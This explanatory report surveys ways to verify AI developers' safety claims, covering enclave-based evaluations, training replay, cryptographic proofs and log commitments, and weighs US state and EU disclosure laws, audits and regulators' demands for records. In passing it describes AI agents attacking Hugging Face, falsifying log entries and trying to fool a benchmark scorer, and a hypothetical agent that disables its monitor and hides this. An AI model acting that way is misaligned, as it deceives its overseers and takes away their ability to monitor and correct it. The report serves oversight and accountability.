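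A secure enclave can protect both the developer and the assessor. It is a part of a computer that encrypts its memory in hardware, so even the computer's owner can't read it. Each chip derives a signing key from a secret that its maker built into it. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes each layer of software as it loads and signs a report of the hashes, called a hardware attestation. The report includes a fresh random number from the person who requested it, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. The developer and the assessor each compare the report with the software they agreed on. If it matches, the developer sends its encrypted model and the assessor sends its encrypted questions. The enclave runs the test, releases the result they agreed to release, and shuts down.

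*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype, built on Amazon's cloud, that ran three benchmarks on a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The runs cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the 12 cents it cost to run the same model on an ordinary graphics chip without an enclave. The paper also gives a figure of 21.7 times, which appears to leave out the cost of the enclave itself. Most of the extra cost came from using general-purpose processors, and the researchers expect that suitable graphics chips would reduce the overhead to about five times.

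Their design also links the test to the service that customers use. The enclave publishes hashes of the model, the test and the result. The developer then serves the model from another enclave, which attaches to each answer a signed statement that it came from the model with that hash. Customers would know they were using the model the assessor tested, but would have to trust the maker of the enclave hardware, in this case Amazon.

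Trask, Messing and colleagues (November 2026) reported in *Double Blind Evals* what they believe is the first test of this kind to protect both a leading developer's secret model and another organisation's secret questions. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave with an NVIDIA H100 chip. The questions, which no model had ever processed, came from MLCommons, an industry consortium that makes benchmarks. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate set of private questions about harmful content. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK institute had used only GPT-2, by then a very old model, and five sample questions.

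Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at less than 5%, but they took that figure from a 2023 NVIDIA article and didn't measure it themselves. They say legal agreements and code review now cause more delay than the hardware. They tested a small model on a single chip, whereas the largest models need many chips working together.

Enclaves protect users against a cloud company that might spy on them, as long as it doesn't collude with the chip maker. In this pilot, Intel and NVIDIA made the chips, but Google, which employs many of the researchers, owned the model, ran the cloud, and signed and verified the attestation. Nobody outside Google could inspect all of its code for running the model, and outsiders can't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm that it matches the published source. AVERI knew it couldn't inspect some of the code and accepted the arrangement. The pilot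 protects well against the questions leaking into training data by accident, but less well against a developer determined to read them.

Even a secure enclave that works perfectly can show only which model ran inside it, not whether the developer is using a more dangerous model elsewhere.

### Checking training

An assessor can check how a developer trained a model by repeating part of the training. The developer saves checkpoints and commits to both the checkpoints and the data it used between them. The assessor takes a checkpoint, trains it on the declared data, and sees whether the result matches the developer's next checkpoint closely enough. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, combine occasional replays with quick fingerprints of the model's behaviour. They say their method can also establish whether or not the training run included particular data.

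The formula for random inspection applies here too. Suppose a developer misreports the data in 100 of the 1,000 stretches of a training run. Replaying 30 random stretches has about a 96% chance of exposing it. If the developer misreports only one stretch, the chance falls to 3%. Replaying 30 stretches costs roughly 3% of the original training bill, which is a lot of money for the largest models.

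Methods that need less computation prove less. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a training ledger, a hash chain that runs from the first weights to the last and is linked to a fingerprint of the training data. The ledger can show that nobody has altered the record since it was made, but not that the training happened as described. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method in which customers recompute selected blocks of a fine-tuning run (extra training that adapts a finished model) inside an enclave.

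With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer would prove mathematically that it did a calculation correctly, and an assessor would verify the proof without seeing the weights. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies this to training, but its reported times are for challenges of only 512 tokens, while training a large model takes trillions.

All of these methods apply to the training run that the developer declares. If the developer later trains the model on other data, the weights will no longer match the ones the assessor checked. The assessor needs a fingerprint of the weights in use to detect this.

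### Checking outputs

An assessor who has a model's weights can check its answers by running it again. The rerun won't match exactly, because tiny rounding differences can change a word and then everything after it. *DiFR* (2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 identical requests to one large model produced 80 different answers, even though the model was set to choose the most likely token every time. The method in *DiFR* reruns the model with the original random seed, which leaves the provider almost no freedom in choosing tokens. In tests, 300 tokens were enough to distinguish a heavily compressed model's answers from genuine ones almost perfectly.

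Ordinary customers can't replay transcripts because they lack the weights, the hidden instructions and the seed (Song, 2026, *FlashProve-Next*). An embedded assessor might have all three, so replay is a practical way to check whether a developer's stored transcripts came from the model it names.

Cryptographic proofs would work for customers too, and they now take much less computation. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a single graphics chip to prove every token of a reply from a model with 32 billion parameters. The proof requires a version of the model that calculates entirely in whole numbers, which picks the same next token as the original only 86.3% of the time. The proofs would be meaningful only if the developer served this altered version. They also reveal a little about the weights, and Solberg says about 20,000 proofs would be enough to leak them, so the system suits open models.

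Anthropic has built FlashProve, a system that hides the model's weights. According to Solberg, whose own system competes with FlashProve, Anthropic tried it on a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with about 400 billion parameters. By default, each proof covers a single token, but an optional setting checks every token of a reply against a looser standard.

Song, an independent researcher with no stated connection to Anthropic, proposes checking random pieces of the ordinary calculation instead. If a share σ of the work is bad, k checks catch it with probability 1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ. Song also allows for a provider that retries up to 2⁶⁴ times until the checks miss the bad work. With σ = 0.5, 105 checks reduce the chance that any of those attempts succeeds to 2⁶⁴ × 0.5¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹, less than one in a trillion. The system runs 105 checks in each of three categories, or 315 in total. But at this setting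 a provider can cheat on just under half of the work every time and still pass. Lowering the limit to 10% takes 2,073 checks in total. Song argues that the usual ways of saving money, such as switching to a smaller model, affect far more than half of the calculation.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) also proposes giving up certainty for speed, by committing to the whole calculation and revealing only parts of it.

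| Method | Largest model and cost reported | What the outsider must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Training replay (Liu and Sharma) | 2 billion parameters; "minimal overhead" for the trainer | That the replays covered any stretch with undeclared data |
| Proof of training (*zkLLMPoT*) | 13 billion; roughly half an hour for 512 tokens, mostly to commit to the weights | That short challenges represent the whole run |
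| Exact proof of outputs (Solberg) | 32 billion; 92.5 seconds and 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, 41–50 times as long as producing them | That the whole-number version behaves like the model people tested |
| FlashProve, as Solberg describes it | 400.7 billion, with 16 billion active per token; about 111 tokens a second on one H100 | The same, and that the default check of one token is enough |
| Random checks of outputs (Song) | 0.6 billion for a full proof; 450 seconds | That any cheating exceeds the permitted share |
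| Partial opening (*Towards Verifiable AI*) | 7 billion; 5.8 milliseconds to commit, compared with 388 seconds for an older full proof | That cheating affects the parts opened |

### What developers use now

No major AI developer appears to use these methods routinely to let outsiders check its internal records. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that audits at their two highest assurance levels were not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Google has since run its enclave pilot. Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's model and doesn't seem to offer proofs to Claude's customers. Apple comes closest to everyday use with Private Cloud Compute, which runs some of its AI features on servers whose software outsiders can inspect. But Apple designed the system to protect users' data, so inspecting that software reveals little about whether the models are safe.

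Developers can commit to their logs now, before better proofs are available. Every day, a company could publish the root of a Merkle tree of its internal transcripts. This 32-byte fingerprint would reveal nothing about the transcripts. If OpenAI had done this in July 2026, the assessors could have compared its transcripts with fingerprints published before the company knew that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Agents with administrator rights would also have had less than a day to alter an entry before the fingerprint covering it became public.

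## Laws that require publication, incident reports and audits

The main laws on advanced AI, in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union, require developers to publish documents about their safety practices and to report serious incidents to the authorities. Developers write most of these documents themselves and make many of the judgements that determine what goes in them. None of these laws requires developers to publish daily fingerprints of their transcripts, though this would cost them almost nothing.

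### What California requires

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the law covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to "large frontier developers", the covered companies that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

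A large developer has to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer tests for catastrophic capabilities, uses outside assessors, secures unreleased weights and manages the risks of internal use. The law prescribes very little of the content beyond these topics. A developer must describe how it uses outside assessors, for example, but could probably comply by saying that it seldom does. It can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

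A developer must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. For smaller developers, the report contains little more than the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outsiders were involved. A system card counts as the report if it contains this information. The developer's own framework defines which modifications are substantial enough to require a new report.

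Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A developer that uses a model only internally therefore never has to publish a report on it. It must still send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summaries are exempt from public records requests.

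SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their own frameworks. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that misreads an ambiguous framework might use this exemption to defend its public statements, but the exemption doesn't excuse its failure to follow the framework.

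Developers can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the unredacted version for five years, so an investigator with legal powers could still ask for it.

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model and fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under SB 53.

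### One incident under SB 53

Suppose a large developer uses an unreleased agent to maintain its own software. On 1 March 2027, an automatic check finds a gap in the agent's logs. On 4 March, an engineer reads the transcript and sees that the agent switched off a monitor and wrote false log entries to hide this. Nobody has been hurt, but on 20 March an internal committee concludes that the episode was serious.

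The developer first has to decide whether the event was a "critical safety incident". The law lists four kinds, and three require actual harm: theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

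The agent plainly deceived its developer, and nobody was testing it. It is much less clear whether the incident meets the last condition. The developer could argue in good faith that an agent that covers up a lapse in software maintenance has not materially increased the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Another developer might conclude that an agent willing to disable its monitor is what the law is meant to cover. If the developer decides that the incident doesn't qualify, it files nothing, and the state will probably never know to question the decision.

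If the developer decides that the incident does qualify, it has 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident" to report it. The report is due on 19 March if the developer discovered the incident when the engineer read the transcript, or on 4 April if it discovered a *critical* incident only when the committee reached its conclusion. The wording seems to allow either reading, so a slow committee could give the company more time. The developer has 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but it can report that incident to any appropriate authority, such as the police.

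The reporting form covers the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The law doesn't require the developer to attach the transcript, identify the checkpoint or explain how it will prevent a repeat. The Office of Emergency Services has to review the report and may pass it to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security.

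The public can't request the report. From January 2027, the office must produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The March incident might appear in the January 2028 edition as part of a total, without the company's name.

The attack on Hugging Face shows how high the threshold for reporting is. It killed nobody and presumably did far less than $1 billion of damage, so only the category for deception could apply. OpenAI's agents falsified log entries and tried to fool a benchmark's scorer, but lawyers could dispute whether this was deception against OpenAI that materially increased a catastrophic risk. Outsiders can't look up whether the company filed a report.

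A developer also can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, such as the break-in that Anthropic overlooked for months, and the reporting period under SB 53 starts only when the developer discovers the incident. The framework has to describe how the developer identifies critical incidents, but the law sets no minimum for how long the developer keeps its logs or how often it searches them. Members of the public can report incidents too, but they would first have to learn about them.

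### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes most of its definitions from SB 53, including that of a critical safety incident. An earlier version set fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, has much lower fines but keeps a 72-hour deadline for incident reports (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

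New York's deadline is shorter and harder for developers to delay. Under the final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the 72 hours can start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. In the hypothetical case, that would probably be when the engineer read the transcript, so the report would be due on 7 March. But the developer still decides whether the risk was catastrophic enough for the incident to count.

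New York and California require developers' safety frameworks to cover the same ten topics, but New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each one, whereas California requires only a description of their approach. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' frameworks as identical, but a New York regulator could use the words "in detail" to reject a vague framework.

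New York has also given its regulator more powers and resources. A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, known as DIGIT, can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements, including for information after an incident. Large developers must register with the office, disclose their major owners and share the cost of running it. A developer needs the office's agreement to send its summaries of internal risk less often than every three months. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a research centre at Binghamton University will help review the frameworks, so someone other than a campaign group will read them.

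The EU's AI Act covers many more models. Since August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe have had to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold.

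A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign it send a safety framework and a report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office, and publish summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Meta refused to sign the code when it came out in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both still have to obey the Act.

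The five-day category fits an attack like the one on Hugging Face better than anything in SB 53. But the Act's duties apply to models that companies put on the European market, and OpenAI says it never intended to release the research model that made up most of the attackers.

Illinois' SB 315 copies most of California's duties, uses New York's 72-hour deadline and adds an annual audit. The bill's text is in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and the Illinois penalties in the table come from Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

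| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ calculations | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ for the systemic-risk duties |
| What the public gets | Framework and release reports | Framework and release reports | Framework, release reports and redacted audit report | Training-content summary; other summaries where necessary |
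| What only officials get | Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk | The same | The same | Full framework, model reports and incident reports |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Outside checks | Developer describes its own approach | Developer describes its own approach | Annual audit of compliance | Outside evaluation under the code, with exceptions |
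| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces it | Attorney General | Attorney General; DIGIT for registration | Attorney General | European Commission |

New York's law expressly bars private lawsuits over violations, and so does Illinois's, according to the bill summary on LegiScan's *IL SB0315* page. California's SB 53 contains no such provision, but only the Attorney General can seek its civil penalties. California and Illinois also protect employees who report dangers. In the EU, the Commission can demand documents and evaluate models itself.

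### Illinois' audits

SB 315 passed the Illinois House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) call the audit requirement a significant step beyond the laws in California and New York. Cooley (2026), in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, sees it as part of a wider shift from disclosure to verification.

From January 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the law. It must report whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. It must also explain its methods and what information it reviewed, which should help readers tell a thorough audit from a superficial one.

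The audit could settle disputes like those between the Midas Project and OpenAI, because the auditor has to judge whether a developer followed its own framework and can read internal documents that a campaign group can't. It is less certain to catch an unreported incident, because the law defines the audit as a check on the section of the Act that covers frameworks, release reports, internal-risk summaries and false statements, while incident reports come under the next section. An auditor who checked whether the developer followed the incident procedures in its framework might still find the agent that switched off its monitor, but nothing explicitly requires the auditor to search the logs for such cases.

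The developer can also slow the auditors' work. To protect its secrets, it may require them to read material on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The law requires the developer to retain an auditor each year but sets no deadline for finishing the audit. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but those come mainly from financial auditing, and nobody has yet agreed on equivalents for advanced AI.

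Once it receives the report, the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It makes the redactions itself, on the same grounds as in California. The state also gets the redacted version. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no provision gives any state body an explicit right to an unredacted copy. Without one, Illinois officials may know no more about an awkward finding than the public does. The Act does exempt unredacted reports in the state's possession from freedom of information requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some of them, perhaps during an investigation.

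SB 315 bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and it prohibits payment that depends on the audit's result. These rules exclude the most obvious conflicts, but the Act's definitions don't explain "financial interest". It is unclear, for example, whether Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic would disqualify Faculty, Accenture's AI business, from auditing Anthropic. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did when their auditors missed most violations.

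### Licensed verifiers

Two California measures of September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, also concern outside auditors. In its original 2025 form, SB 813 would have had the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits over harm. AB 1405 started as a plan for a state register of AI auditors, through which the public could report an auditor's misconduct. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would rely on licensed verification organisations.

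Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed the idea behind licensing in 2019 and called it "regulatory markets". A government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum acceptable risk of a serious cyberattack, and license private organisations to check that developers achieved them. Each developer would have to hire one of these organisations, and the government would supervise the organisations instead of every model.

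Licensing private verifiers has several advantages. Governments struggle to match the salaries that AI companies pay, whereas private verifiers could charge developers enough to hire good people. Verifiers could also change their tests in weeks, while a legislature may take a year to amend a law. SB 315, for instance, passed the legislature in May 2026 but won't produce an audit until 2028. Several states could also accept the same licensed verifier, so a developer would not have to explain its monitoring system to each state separately.

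Critics object that developers would hire the verifiers that assess them. A verifier that fails a model may lose the client to a more lenient competitor. The government could threaten to revoke a lenient verifier's licence, but whether this works depends on how many clients the verifier would lose.

Suppose a verifier has N equally valuable clients, and one of them will leave if it gets a bad report. An honest verifier keeps N − 1 clients. A lenient one keeps all N, unless the government catches it and revokes its licence, in which case it loses them all. If the chance of getting caught is p, the lenient verifier can expect to keep N × (1 − p) clients. Honesty pays better when

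N − 1 > N × (1 − p), or p > 1/N

A 5% chance of getting caught is enough to make honesty worthwhile for a verifier with 20 clients, but the chance has to exceed 50% if the verifier has only two. Only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, so a specialist verifier might easily have just two clients. The government would then have to recheck a large share of the verifier's work, and would need many of the experts it had hoped to do without.

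A verifier with other business has more to lose, and some verifiers will be honest for reasons other than money. But the calculation suggests that a licence alone won't solve the problem. The government could stop developers from choosing their verifiers, so that a verifier wouldn't lose a client by writing an unfavourable report. If the certificate protects the developer from lawsuits, as in the first version of SB 813, a lenient verifier could leave victims worse off than no verifier at all.

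### Insurers as an alternative

Some critics would rather rely on liability insurers. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has argued that developers of dangerous models should have to carry insurance against the harm they cause. Because the insurer would have to pay for that harm, it would have a reason to find out how dangerous a model is before setting a price. It could require access to transcripts or an outside assessment as a condition of cover. A developer that lied to the insurer would risk losing its cover, which could cost it far more than a $1 million fine.

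In the nineteenth century, companies that insured steam boilers also sent engineers to inspect them. Boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn which ones were dangerous, and each explosion was small enough for them to pay for. AI catastrophes are too rare for insurers to learn from in this way and too large for them to pay for, so insurers have much weaker reasons to prevent them.

Say a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster, and a new safeguard would halve it. The safeguard reduces the expected damage by

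0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million a year

But if the policy pays out at most $1 billion, the insurer's expected saving is only 0.0005 × $1 billion, or $500,000 a year. The insurer then has little reason to insist on a safeguard that costs $5 million, even though the safeguard would be well worth that to everyone else. A higher limit would help, but few insurers could pay $100 billion, and with no past disasters to learn from, they would have to guess the odds.

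Insurance looks more promising for smaller incidents, such as agents breaking into other companies' systems, because these have already happened several times and insurers can estimate the victims' losses. It would inform the public less, since insurers have no duty to publish what they find. Outsiders might learn that a developer was insured and perhaps what premium it paid, which would at least indicate how someone with money at stake judged the risk.

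### Challenges in court and from Washington

Developers have also challenged disclosure laws in court. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data, with details such as its sources or owners, its approximate size, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued just before the law took effect, arguing that it violated the First Amendment by forcing the company to speak and that it took the company's trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California.

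The judge refused because xAI had not made a strong enough case for suspending the law, which leaves open whether the law is valid. The free-speech argument has some force in the Ninth Circuit, which in 2024 sided with X, the social media company that Elon Musk also owns, against a California law that made platforms report how they defined and dealt with hate speech and misinformation. The court treated those reports as compelled opinions on controversial subjects. But states have more freedom to require factual, uncontroversial statements about a product, and a description of a dataset seems closer to an ingredients list than to an opinion about hate speech.

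SB 53 might be harder to defend on this point than AB 2013. A safety framework is partly a statement of what the company considers catastrophic and how much risk it will accept, which looks more like an opinion. But large developers published such frameworks voluntarily before the law required them, and SB 53 lets them choose what to promise. Confidential reports to officials also raise fewer free-speech problems than forced publication.

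The trade-secret argument threatens AB 2013 more than SB 53. In a 1984 case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that a government may owe compensation if it discloses them after promising confidentiality. A company that hands over data knowing that the government may publish it has a much weaker claim. SB 53 largely avoids the issue by allowing redactions for trade secrets. AB 2013 has no general exception for them, so a developer that believes its list of sources is a secret can't just redact it.

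The federal government may remove the state laws. In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. According to IAPP, the order allows the Justice Department to sue states and the government to reduce their broadband funding. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and New York finished its law despite the order.

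The states have prepared for a federal standard. California can accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own if they are at least substantially equivalent. New York can too, but developers must then send it copies of their federal reports. Illinois would accept a federal system only if it also required independent audits. These clauses work if Congress replaces the state laws with something similar, but if it overrides them without a replacement, developers could stop filing. Outsiders would then depend again on what companies choose to disclose.

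### What developers have filed so far

In California, developers have published release reports and frameworks, such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. Incident reports and internal-risk summaries are confidential, so the public doesn't know how many the state has received. No penalty under SB 53 appears to be public, and the Attorney General's November suit against OpenAI relies on other laws.

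New York can't penalise anyone under the RAISE Act before it takes effect in January 2027, but the state has prepared more visibly. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that DIGIT got its first full-time employee in September. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that by late November the state had opened its registration portal, issued guidance with quarterly deadlines for internal-risk summaries, and announced an AI enforcement unit in the Attorney General's office. Illinois has no audits yet. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026 but doesn't seem to have done so.

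State regulators may soon have different information about the same developer, since it might report an incident in New York that it judged too minor to report in California. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Officials could then compare what a company told each state. The public will have to wait for the annual summaries, which start in California in 2027, New York in 2028 and Illinois in 2029.

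## Demands for records by regulators, legislatures and courts

The states' annual summaries won't include transcripts, so an official or litigant who wants a particular transcript has to demand it. A duty to publish covers every large developer, but each developer writes its own document. A compulsory demand goes to one company, specifies which records it must produce or which questions it must answer, and sets a deadline. The company can face penalties for refusing or lying.

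Suppose a regulator wants the transcripts of an agent's runs on one night in July. It needs a law that lets it request this kind of record from this company. Its request has to describe the transcripts clearly enough for the company to find them. The company may object that they are irrelevant, private or too expensive to collect, or that legal privilege protects them because they contain confidential advice from lawyers. In a lawsuit, the judge can address privacy and trade secret concerns with a protective order, which limits who may read the material and how they may use it. Agencies have their own confidentiality rules. The company then produces the transcripts, either as copies or on a computer it controls, and the regulator can use them to question an engineer or support a penalty.

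| | EU information request | US Federal Trade Commission demand | US Senate subpoena | Discovery in a US lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it can cover | Information needed to check compliance with the AI Act | Documents, answers and testimony about possible breaches of consumer law | Documents and testimony for a legislative inquiry | Material relevant to the case and proportionate to its needs |
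| Who rules on objections | The Commission, then the EU's courts | The agency's commissioners, then a federal court | The committee, then a court if the Senate seeks enforcement | The judge |
| Penalty for refusing | A fine | Contempt of court, once a court has ordered compliance | Prosecution for contempt of Congress, or a court order | Sanctions, up to losing the case |
| Who sees the records | Officials and their experts | Agency staff, mostly in confidence | The committee, which can publish them | The other side; the public if they reach the open court file |

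### The European Commission

Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand that developers of general-purpose models hand over the documents the Act requires them to keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

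If the developer's answers aren't enough, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. The developer has to provide access through an API or other technical means, which can include source code, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests.

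Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But the Commission can require measures against a systemic risk only if its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, so it needs to be able to test advanced models well. In September it was still building secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). A recall would take a model off the European market, but the developer could still use it internally in California.

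The Commission sent its first requests on 29 August 2026. In one set, it asked developers of advanced models about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks about compliance. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, were answering questions about safety, but this seems to merge the two sets.

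On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their incidents, including how many there were and which occurred in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, as saying that both companies had filed incident reports but that her officials lacked an overall view. The officials had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. The Commission was still analysing the answers to its August questions, and it doesn't appear to have opened a formal investigation since.

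The November questions could fill some gaps in the incident reports, but the answers depend on how well each company searches its logs, because Articles 91 to 93 don't let officials enter a developer's offices and search for themselves. OpenAI might also object to questions about the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, though it would have less reason to refuse questions about GPT-5.6 Sol.

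### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The investigation began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) says the investigation concerns unfair or deceptive acts and potential harm to consumers.

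On 14 October, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands. These are subpoenas that an agency can issue without a judge's approval, and they can require documents, written answers and sworn testimony. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the FTC wants documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and that it plans to question top executives and later send demands to other AI companies. These details come from one unnamed source who spoke to Axios. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* says the FTC could make the companies testify before Congress, but this seems to be a mistake, since the FTC takes testimony for its own investigations.

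A company can petition the FTC's commissioners to narrow or cancel a demand. The FTC normally publishes these petitions, so outsiders can learn something from them about what the agency asked for. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

The FTC can most easily ask about a developer's internal tests when the developer has made public claims about them. For example, if a company tells customers that it constantly monitors its agents, its logs are relevant to whether that claim is deceptive. The FTC would have more trouble investigating a model that the company had never told anyone about, unless the model harmed consumers.

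In 2024, the FTC used another kind of compulsory order to study the AI industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It required Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI to provide information about their investments and partnerships (O'Brien, 2024, *FTC opens investigation into Big Tech's partnerships with leading AI startups*). Agency staff published a report in January 2025. The current inquiry concerns possible violations, so most of what the companies hand over will probably stay confidential unless the FTC sues. As of 1 October, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violations (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*), and it seems to have announced no findings by early December.

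### Congress

Senator Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman of the Senate's disaster management subcommittee, began investigating the Hugging Face attack in September. He sent Sam Altman a letter on 9 September with 16 questions and a 1 October deadline for answers and documents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. Hawley asked about every incident since OpenAI's founding in which its agents had compromised test environments or outside systems, and why the company had continued testing after it saw signs of "rogue AI activity".

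METR's report was one of Hawley's main sources, but the assessors had not examined when OpenAI first knew about the agents' behaviour. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* points out that Hawley went further than the report when he wrote that OpenAI knew and let the tests continue. He needs OpenAI's internal messages, or testimony from its staff, to establish whether it did.

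OpenAI could decline to answer the letter without breaking the law, although a lie in its answer could be a crime. Senate committees can issue subpoenas under their own rules. If a company defies one, the Senate can refer the company for prosecution or ask a court to enforce the subpoena. Hawley doesn't appear to have issued a subpoena, and neither he nor OpenAI appears to have published any answers. When the inquiry began, an OpenAI spokesperson told AP that the company had already investigated extensively and published a detailed report (*Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

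Members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI for its internal incident logs by 24 August and received part of them a week late, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). The magazine, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, doubted that OpenAI would answer Hawley fully. Greg Casar, a Democratic representative, complained to Altman that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was not public release.

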